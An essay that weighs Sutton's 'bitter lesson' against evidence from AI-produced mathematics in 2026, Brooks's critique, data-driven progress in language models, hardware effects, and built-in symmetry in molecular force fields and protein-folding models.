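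On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, while people did little more than choose the questions. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error. The model could produce mathematics without formal proof, but readers of the 55% of manuscripts without proof code had to find any mistakes themselves.

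The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed on October 26. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three choices, as in "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away". With *n* choices there are 2^*n* combinations. Faster methods than trying them all have long existed, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough.

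Anthropic posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal version of its Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. This is the clearest case of a system making a major discovery without expert guidance. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People found these simpler proofs only after a machine had shown that the result was true.

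People played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard formula for counting them is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

Alpöge worked with an internal Claude model. By his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he chose to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and found the right setting for them, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that AI could not have done it alone. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis in August,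 and it found a related result but no proof. But the models may have improved in between, so Alpöge's guidance may not explain the whole difference.

The proof also draws heavily on existing mathematics. After a first look, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory to other fields. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, and says that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. The comparison is also apt because both were hybrids, in which a general method did an enormous amount of work and experts supplied some of the judgement. Unlike Deep Blue, however, Claude was not built for one problem, and Alpöge's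 advice was not part of its design.

Marcus calls the 250,000-page proof "hardly elegant". Reading it at ten pages a day would take 68 years. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it massively.

### Lean and Sutton's division

Nobody had to read the Riemann proof to establish that it is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

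1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several separate checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers went through the whole proof in less than half an hour.

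Lean is the kind of elegant design that the bitter lesson seems to count against. People wrote its rules, which are few and precise, and logicians can prove facts about them. Like Cyc, it requires every statement to be written in strict logic. But its rules determine only whether a proof is valid, not how to find one. The rules of Go are similar, and DeepMind could give them to AlphaZero and still claim that it learned the game by itself.

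Sutton's views are compatible with such a tool. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argued that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. A reliable checker also makes additional compute more useful, because a system can attempt a million proofs and learn from the few that pass, without a mathematician checking them. AlphaProof learned this way. Sutton objects to structure that hinders search and learning, whereas Lean's structure helps them scale.

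Mathlib is harder to classify. It holds definitions and theorems that people have formalised over many years, so it is hand-built knowledge by any ordinary standard, and Alpöge's proof depends on it directly. AI systems are now adding to such knowledge much faster than people did. The Riemann proof has 175,187 modules, about twenty times as many as Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland called the result "a human triumph" and credited the people who developed Lean and language models (*Scientific American*, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

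Writing the formal statement is the part of the process that still depends most on human judgement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people formally stated the Riemann hypothesis before any machine had a proof. If they had made a subtle mistake, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

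## Does the record show what Sutton says it shows?

In games, speech, vision and language, general methods have overtaken hand-built ones, though often later and less completely than Sutton suggests. Some critics accept that history but dispute his conclusion. They argue that people have kept supplying knowledge, only in different places, or that Sutton picked fields that fit his pattern.

### Brooks's reply

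About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, Brooks published *A Better Lesson*, which gives six reasons for thinking the essay wrong. His main complaint is that learning systems still need a great deal of human intelligence, and that it is "sleight of hand" to overlook this because the work has moved elsewhere. More than seven years of results now bear on his six points.

Brooks began with convolutional networks, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. But Google's largest Vision Transformer, which lacks convolution's assumptions, took less computation to train than the best comparable convolutional network. It did need a huge collection of images to perform well, so Brooks was right about anyone without Google's data. Walton (2025), in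 *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, notes that the assumptions behind convolution can also mislead. In a QR code, for example, neighbouring squares do little to predict one another.

Brooks next described a network that read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit because of pieces of tape on it. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in most lighting. Brooks argued that collecting and labelling enough pictures to teach a network this would build in as much knowledge as programming it directly. Labels have mattered less since then. Meta's DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, and language models get most of their training from ordinary text. But people still decide what to collect, and that choice matters a great deal for language models.

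He also said that most problems needed a person to design a specific network and training procedure. The transformer has weakened this objection, since much the same design now works for text, images and speech. Inventing it took ingenuity, but researchers could reuse it in other fields, whereas Deep Blue's 8,000 features were useless outside chess. Sutton has always allowed for clever algorithms that scale, so this point does not contradict his argument.

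Brooks complained that networks needed up to billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and that many networks were too expensive for any but very large companies to train. Both complaints still largely apply. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data, and thinks developers have mostly given them wider and better data. Brooks also called this way of training networks unsustainable, but companies have kept multiplying their training compute.

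Brooks's forecast about chips has done badly. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty, which would mean a gain of about 11% in three years. Epoch AI puts growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, which implies a doubling every 21 months and a 3.3-fold gain in three years. Brooks's worry about power has held up better. He compared the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computers used with the human brain's 20. Sutton's new company hopes to run a trillion-parameter system on 20 watts within five to ten years, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix…* (2026).

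Brooks expected engineers to need new special-purpose chips for every new problem. They mostly haven't, because similar networks now work for so many problems. But the chips they use tie the industry to that kind of network, which may be a bigger problem than the one he described.

Brooks concluded that people should judge a solution by its total cost, including the human ingenuity and energy it takes. That is sensible, but it does not always favour hand-built systems. Suppose a general design takes 1,000 person-years to develop and then serves 500 tasks with little further work. Building a separate system by hand for each task, at 50 person-years each, would take 25,000 person-years.

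### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Language models are harder to classify, because they get their knowledge from text that people wrote. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that they use massive computation but also put in "lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them, and he would count that as another instance of the bitter lesson. In August 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example. They allowed enormous scaling, but the internet is finite, and he thinks relying on it will eventually limit them.

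The Next Web cites a projection by Epoch AI that developers will have used all public human text, around 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Many companies therefore train on synthetic data, which is computer-generated text or simulations. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". His co-founder Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone that navigates by echolocation, for example, a company would first have to hire experts in echolocation. The interviewer replied that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulations and correct them whenever they differed from the real world.

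The experimental evidence on synthetic data is mixed. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if the synthetic data is added to human data rather than replacing it. Javed's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where proof checkers or tests can be used to identify good examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is more optimistic than Sutton, and concludes that a shortage of data would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it.

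In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, October 2025), Patel replied that imitating people and learning from reward are complementary, because imitation gives a model a starting point from which it can earn rewards. If a problem has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and a model guesses at random from 50,000 possible tokens at each step, it will succeed about once in 10^94 attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward to learn from. A model that has learned from human text and gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 will succeed about once in 87 attempts. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, makes a similar argument about evolution and culture, and warns that learning everything from scratch would probably take an enormous amount of compute.

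Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed before industry could build solar panels. He also points out that AlphaGo became superhuman after learning from human games, although AlphaZero later did better without them. He thinks human data isn't necessarily harmful, but stops helping much at sufficient scale. Sutton answers that starting with human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice.

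Mathematical results from 2026 support Patel, since models first trained on human text went on to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. Sutton had already set mathematics apart in the interview, calling it closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. Patel concedes that language models do not keep learning while people use them, that they need far too much data, and that the supply of human data is limited. He expects that if language models reach human-level general intelligence first, the systems they build next will follow Sutton's vision.

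Sutton's essay discusses knowledge that AI researchers put into their systems. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that this leaves a loophole for knowledge that other people put into the training data. Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled readers on this point. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, covering whatever positions it needs to study, and all of them are equally reliable. But people have to write the texts that LLMs train on, and the quality of a text depends on why they wrote it.

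Developers also select text to improve results on particular tests. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. Collecting examples works for common patterns, which turn up in almost any large sample. But language has a huge number of rare ones, and developers don't know which a model has missed. Rogers argues that synthetic text can teach a model what a summary looks like but cannot supply the facts to put in it. She concludes that systems that model human knowledge will always depend on people to provide it.

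*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) measures how much the choice of training text matters. Patel and Han took one published model design and one public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design. This supports Rogers's view that better data accounts for much of the progress, although the difference may be smaller for large models, which have room to store a lot of mediocre text. The 2025 collection also complicates her comparison with hand-written rules, because its makers selected texts partly with a program they had trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

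People cite Sutton's essay both for and against language models because they compare the models with different systems. A language model is a general method compared with a translation program full of grammar rules, which it beat by scaling. But it depends more on human knowledge than an agent that learns from its own actions. AlphaGo was likewise more general than earlier Go programs but more dependent on human knowledge than AlphaZero.

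### Methods designed by AI

If people now contribute mainly by designing methods, AI systems might take over that work too. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tested six AI agents on six tasks, including recognising bird species, classifying emotions in text and forecasting weather data. Each agent attempted each task with and without a set of human papers and code, making 72 configurations. In each, the agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics chip and could submit up to ten methods.

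To compare these methods with human ones, Yang and colleagues collected 327 human entries and divided the methods for each task into modules, such as preparing the data or combining predictions. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they make different choices. For example, if an agent copies a published method but averages the predictions of several models at the end, the distance is 1.

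- Ten of the 72 configurations matched or beat the best human result. Eight of these were on emotion classification, one was on birds and one on weather.
- Eight of those ten produced a winning method that differed from a human design in at most two modules.
- Of all the methods the agents submitted, 45.3% matched a human design in every module, and another 28.4% differed in one.
- 96.8% fitted within the range of designs that the researchers had drawn up from human work.

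Only two of the 60 agent configurations with internet access searched for existing work on the task. Giving the agents papers and code improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and made it worse in 15. The agents had probably already learned the human designs during training, which supports Brooks's claim that human ingenuity is still present, but in a different place.

The study doesn't show that AI systems are less original than people. Yang and colleagues did not measure how far each new human method departed from earlier ones, and many human papers also change only a module or two. The researchers counted a new choice within an existing module as inside the human range. They also gave every agent the same small budget, so they did not test whether more compute would lead to more unusual designs, as Sutton might expect.

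### Which problems count as AI?

Nielsen objects that Sutton ignores most of what computers do. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. Programmers write down exactly what these should do, and the results work very well.

Another of his examples is integer factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. The obvious method is to try every divisor up to the number's square root. For a 100-digit number, that could take 10^50 divisions. The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, uses the fact that a difference of two squares is easy to factor:

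91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13

The sieve looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target number, and needs roughly 10^15 steps for a 100-digit number. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take about 230 years for trying divisors to become as fast as the sieve is today.

Sutton's defenders could reply that factoring and operating systems are not AI. Nielsen thinks this reply avoids the problem by reserving the term "AI" for problems that people have trouble solving by understanding them. He is right that this makes the historical record look more one-sided than it is. But his examples are weaker than when he wrote, because AI systems can now find such algorithms. The Claude model that found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT used learning to produce an exact, symbolic procedure. Explicit rules may remain the best way to run a calculator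 even if people stop writing them.

Sutton's examples are also problems with a clear score. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, argues that researchers took up chess because they believed a machine would need human-like intelligence to play it well. Deep Blue won without it, which by that standard showed that chess was a poor measure of intelligence. The researchers who had wanted to understand human thought therefore had some reason to be disappointed. This criticism does not apply to speech recognition, where people only wanted a machine that recognised words.

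The choice of examples matters more because, as Nielsen complains, "ultimately" sets no date. Sutton can treat any field where hand-built systems still lead as unfinished, so no field can count against him.

### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats computation as a single resource that keeps getting cheaper, but chips do some calculations much faster than others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

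Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until decades later. Deep networks were poorly suited to ordinary processors, which handle instructions one after another and fetch data through a narrow channel. Training a network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, work that a chip can split into many small calculations and do at the same time. Graphics chips, developed for video games and film, turned out to be good at this. In 2012 one team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

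This history partly supports Sutton, since a general method lost for decades and won once it had enough compute. But its success depended on a chip designed for something else, and different chips might have favoured a different method. Capsule networks, a type of vision network meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed for standard networks. Nobody knows how they would have done on hardware built for them, and Hooker admits such questions are hard to test. When she wrote, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop.

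*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about current AI, warning that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts with noise or blanks and refines the whole text over several steps. The record therefore shows that general methods suited to the available chips have beaten hand-built systems. It is much weaker evidence of how those methods compare with general methods that never had suitable chips.

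### Gains that depend on scale

Compute also improves performance more with some algorithms than with others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates which ideas made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An earlier estimate of the total improvement was 22,000-fold, meaning the newer methods needed 1/22,000 of the compute to reach the same performance.

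The researchers first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can connect any two tokens in a passage directly. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. An advantage grows this way when one method improves faster with compute than another. If method A needs 1,000 times as much compute to halve its error and method B needs 500 times as much, B's advantage doubles with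 each halving and reaches eightfold after three.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the budgets of 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers produced a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that by 3.7, and the remaining changes brought the total to about 3,360-fold. The two largest changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for dividing up gains that multiply.

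Sutton can take this as support, because the most valuable idea was one that made better use of more compute. Brooks can point out that people came up with that idea, and that without it the compute available in 2023 would have achieved far less. The result also makes Sutton's advice harder to follow, because an algorithm that scales well may look unimpressive in a small test, or even do worse than its rival. Researchers may have to use a lot of compute to find out which methods scale well.

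The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and extrapolating the trend to 2023 budgets magnifies small errors. Researchers have also spent much less effort learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data, which Patel and Han found so important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two findings and suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that matter more at scale.

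### What would count against the lesson

Patel asked Sutton in 2025 what would happen once AI systems could do AI research. Human experts are scarce, which is one reason hand-built knowledge scales badly. If millions of AI systems could research a problem, and their number grew with compute, it might make sense to have them build a tailored solution for each task. Sutton doubted that they would need to, but in response he limited the lesson to "a particular period in history" and did not insist that it would still apply.

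According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, also divides the history into periods, with an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. Nielsen expects the lesson to weaken slowly as hardware progress slows, but guesses that computing power per dollar could still grow a millionfold or more over the next few decades. A millionfold increase would take about 35 years at 49% a year.

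Sutton expects hand-built systems to do well at first, so one that leads today is not evidence against him. A forecast with a date would be a fairer test. For knowledge that saves a factor of ten in compute, the date would be between seventeen months and six years away at current growth rates. If researchers gave the general method ten times as much compute and it still trailed long after that date, the lesson would have failed in that field. To answer the charge of selection, they would have to choose the fields before they knew the results.

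Researchers could also measure, at several scales, how much compute built-in knowledge saves, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. Sutton's argument holds only if the saving shrinks as compute grows. Convolution is already a mild counterexample, since convolutional networks have kept pace with Vision Transformers even at very large scale.

Sutton's prediction about language models may be the easiest to check. It will have been wrong if public text runs out between 2026 and 2032 and, with similar amounts of compute, systems that start from human writing still outperform those that learn only from experience. His account of chess, speech and vision could still be right.

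## When built-in structure keeps its advantage

Whether built-in knowledge saves less compute at larger scales, as Sutton's argument requires, depends a great deal on whether the knowledge is true.

### An invented example

Suppose two teams work on the same task, each with *C* times today's compute. The numbers here are made up. One team uses a general method whose error is *C*^(−0.25), so it needs 16 times as much compute to halve its error. The other team builds in assumptions that are slightly wrong, and its error is 0.10 + 0.2 × *C*^(−0.5). More compute soon makes the second term negligible, but it doesn't reduce the 0.10, which comes from the wrong assumptions.

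The two methods reach the same error near *C* = 9,200, after about 13 doublings of compute. That takes 26 years if compute doubles every two years and less than seven if it doubles every six months, and Sutton's "ultimately" could refer to either period. Until then the structured method has the lower error, although its error has almost stopped falling by *C* = 100.

Now suppose the built-in assumptions are exactly true, and the structured method's error is 0.3 × *C*^(−0.25).

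| Compute (*C*) | Error of general method | Error with slightly wrong structure | Error with exactly true structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.0095 |

If the structured method's assumptions are true, the curves never cross. The general method always needs (1/0.3)^4, or about 120, times as much compute to match the structured one.

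A method built on true assumptions could still fall behind eventually if those assumptions made learning harder. If the structured method's error fell only as 0.3 × *C*^(−0.2), the general method would overtake it, but only after compute had grown by a factor of nearly 30 billion. Sutton's claim that progress levels off therefore depends on the built-in assumptions being wrong or making learning harder. Most of the knowledge in his examples was approximate, like the value of a rook. Physics and chemistry provide a different test because some of their assumptions are exact, including symmetries, which Sutton lists among the things to leave out.

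### Equivariance

If someone turns a molecule around, the forces on its atoms turn with it. Suppose an atom feels a force of 2 units pointing east. After a quarter-turn anticlockwise, it feels a force of 2 units pointing north. A network is equivariant if its predictions always behave this way:

*f*(*Rx*) = *R f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the arrangement of the atoms, *f*(*x*) is the predicted forces and *R* is any rotation. Rotating the molecule and then predicting gives the same answer as predicting and then rotating the forces. The molecule's energy has no direction, so rotation should not change the predicted energy.

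An ordinary network has to learn rotational symmetry from examples. Researchers often help by training it on randomly rotated copies of the data, a method called data augmentation. The remaining error falls only with the square root of the number of copies, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), so a hundred copies reduce it about tenfold. An equivariant network doesn't need the copies, because its designers allow only operations that preserve this symmetry. But those operations often run slowly on chips designed for multiplying large tables of numbers, as the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) explains.

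One of the most direct tests of whether equivariance still helps at scale comes from Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They simulated solid objects falling and colliding, and trained two kinds of transformer to predict where the objects would be a moment later. Varying the training compute from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, they fitted these curves to the prediction error:

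- Ordinary transformer: 1.03 / *C*^0.268
- Equivariant transformer: 0.14 / *C*^0.236

*C* is now the number of operations. Over the range they tested, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary transformer's, and the ordinary one would need about 13 times as much compute to match it. Taken literally, the curves cross at around 10^27 operations, but the exponents are uncertain enough that they could be equal, in which case the curves would never cross. This looks much more like the invented example with true assumptions than the one with wrong assumptions.

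The practical advantage may be smaller. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant software used the chips less efficiently. That difference could cancel most of a 13-fold saving. The equivariant transformer's lead grew when training examples were scarce, but data augmentation eliminated that increase if the ordinary transformer went through the examples thousands of times. The study also covers only one task, and its largest training runs used about a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models at the time.

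### Neural force fields

A neural force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Chemists can calculate these from quantum mechanics, but the calculations are slow. A network trained on the results can give nearly the same answers much faster, which lets chemists simulate how larger groups of atoms move.

Equivariance helped a lot when data was scarce. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, describes NequIP, an equivariant force field that trained on 133 examples and matched or beat earlier models of water and ice trained on 133,500. Its error also fell faster as the data increased, whereas a better algorithm usually lowers the error at every data size without making it fall faster. The baseline in that comparison already predicted the same energy however the molecule was turned. NequIP's gain came from keeping track of directions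 throughout the network, so it doesn't measure the value of symmetry as a whole.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. Error fell as a power of compute, with a different exponent for each kind of network.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase in compute |
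|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | None built in | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Tracks simple directions | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Tracks directions in fine detail | 0.403 | 40% |

If these trends continued, eSEN's lead over the plain network would keep growing, which is the opposite of what Sutton predicts. Neither data augmentation nor an extra penalty for breaking the symmetry changed the plain network's exponent.

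But the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC scaled better than EGNN although it has no directional features, perhaps because it considers four atoms at a time. The plain network got worse with more layers, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had given up on standard transformers because training was unstable. They also used only models that fit on one chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. Finer directional detail did improve the exponent within eSEN, which is a cleaner comparison.

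Larger experiments have mostly found the opposite. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model architecture on the atomic coordinates of four million molecules. With a billion parameters, it was about as accurate as a six-million-parameter eSEN trained with the same compute, and it ran faster despite its size. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated almost exactly with it.

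Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, had even better results with PET, a network with no built-in rotational symmetry. On a benchmark for identifying stable materials, it scored 0.924 against eSEN's 0.925. On a collection of molecules, it predicted energies better than eSEN in all seven categories and forces better in five. PET needed three times as many passes through the molecular data, but each pass took less compute, and they estimate that the total was similar. If every plain network had the poor exponent that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured, a 730-million-parameter PET should have fallen far behind on the materials benchmark. That exponent probably reflects the particular network they used more than plain networks in general.

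Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of Sutton's pattern in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*. They gave a network optional hints about the angles and distances between atoms. With four million training molecules, removing the hints from an 85-million-parameter model raised its force error by 10%. With 102 million molecules, removing them raised the force error by only 2.5%, slightly lowered the energy error, and made the model 3.6 times as fast. This shows that hints about geometry lose their value with scale. Neither version had rotational symmetry built in, so the experiment leaves open whether equivariance loses its value too.

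Other results favour equivariance or show no clear winner. An equivariant version of the network in *Zatom-1* (2026) trained faster and scored higher on molecular tasks, although the paper reports that molecular modellers had turned against equivariance after the success of AlphaFold 3. In particle physics, Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues found that a network with built-in symmetries and one that had learned from large-scale training performed similarly on three difficult tasks. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* calls the evidence conflicting and cites experiments in which, contrary to the usual expectation, augmentation worked better with little data and built-in symmetry gained more from additional data.

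The evidence shows that a large enough plain network can do without built-in rotational symmetry, and that engineering details, such as how well a design suits the chips, can matter as much as the symmetry. It doesn't show that the symmetry becomes a handicap at scale.

### Which structure researchers keep

Researchers who stop building rotational symmetry into their networks usually still build in other symmetries. Bigi and colleagues explain this by estimating how many altered copies of an example a network would have to see to learn each symmetry. They assume it must resolve atoms' positions to within 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the atoms that matter most are within about 4 ångströms.

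- Mirror images: two versions, including the original.
- Rotations: about 20,000, the number of patches 0.1 ångström across that cover a sphere of that radius.
- Reordering: 30 neighbouring atoms can appear in 30! orders, or about 3 × 10^32.
- Shifts in position: infinitely many, since a molecule can be anywhere in space.

By this count, a network can learn rotations from a large dataset but cannot learn the other symmetries, except mirror images. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a network can generalise without seeing every case. Kreiman and colleagues numbered the atoms in their molecules, then shuffled the numbers. The network's energy predictions changed by less than 5% of its usual error, though it had seen only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. They still recommend building in this symmetry because it is easy to do.

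Qu and colleagues also keep a good deal of physics. Their network's predictions don't depend on a molecule's position or the order of its atoms. The network calculates forces from the energy so that simulations conserve energy, and it adds up the energies of separate parts. It has to learn only rotation and the effects of distant atoms. The designers chose what to keep by how hard each fact was to learn and how easy it was to build in, though Sutton would still call the design a move in his direction.

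### Problems with learned and built-in symmetry

Learned symmetry is only approximate. Qu and colleagues measured how closely their network's predicted forces rotated with its input, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.68 before training and 0.9999 afterwards. But on the stricter test in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), networks with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 and mostly 1.000, while three families without it, including PET and Qu and colleagues' AllScAIP, scored near zero. The paper suggests training these networks on more rotated copies of the data, which takes little compute.

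Small errors in symmetry can change the outcome of a calculation. Bigi and colleagues give the example of titanium atoms in a cubic arrangement that is unstable at low temperatures. Because the arrangement is so symmetrical, the forces on each atom cancel, and an equivariant model leaves the atoms where they are. PET's slight asymmetries are enough to push them into a more stable arrangement. A chemist looking for stable materials might welcome this, but one who wants to study the original arrangement would have to impose its symmetry separately.

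Built-in symmetry can have a more serious problem, a real version of the 0.10 in the invented example. Many equivariant networks describe directions only up to a fixed level of detail, much as a compass with eight points cannot record a bearing of 30 degrees exactly. *Diagnosing Spectral Ceilings in Equivariant Neural Force Fields* (2026) finds that this limits what such a network can represent, and that making the network wider does not raise the limit. Designers can allow more detail, but the computation needed to combine directions grows with the cube of the level, so twice the detail takes about eight times as much computation. Rotational symmetry is exactly true, but the limit on detail is an approximation that designers add to make the calculation practical.

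Cranmer, who works on machine learning in physics, pointed out in a 2025 essay that building in true symmetries sometimes makes results worse even without such a ceiling. Cranmer tentatively suggests that they make training harder. This is plausible because training improves a network in many small steps, and an equivariant network has to keep the symmetry at every one. A plain network can pass through settings that break the symmetry on the way to better ones that respect it. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* likewise says that removing the constraint may make training easier. If so, building in true knowledge can obstruct learning, and Sutton's advice to leave it out could be good even in physics.

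### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting that shape from the chain was one of biology's great unsolved problems. AlphaFold 2 made the breakthrough with a lot of specialised design:

1. It looks up related proteins from other species and aligns their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they are probably close together in the folded protein.
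2. It keeps a table describing the relationship between every pair of amino acids.
3. It updates each entry in that table using a third amino acid, a step known as a triangle update. For example, if A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A can be at most 9 from C.
4. It uses geometry that turns with the protein.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped the last of these. Its designers found that the network did not need built-in rotation or translation and wrote that "we omit them to simplify the machine learning architecture". They kept the table of pairs and the triangle calculations, which are still in use. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) aims to make the triangle step faster.

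Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Apple went further with *SimpleFold*, a folding model built from standard transformer blocks, without aligned sequences, a table of pairs or triangle updates. The model learned to handle rotation from randomly rotated examples. They compared it with AlphaFold 2 and with ESMFold, which replaces the aligned sequences with a language model trained on proteins but keeps the table of pairs. The scores are averages on two standard tests, where 1 means a perfect match with the protein's overall shape.

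| Model | Aligned sequences | Table of pairs | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier test but is well behind on the harder one, CASP14. Most of that gap probably has little to do with geometry, since ESMFold keeps the table of pairs and does slightly worse than SimpleFold. Neither model uses aligned sequences, and both do badly on CASP14. Those sequences are evidence about the protein, and a general network could use them too, so their value doesn't count against general methods. But people chose to look them up because of what they knew about evolution.

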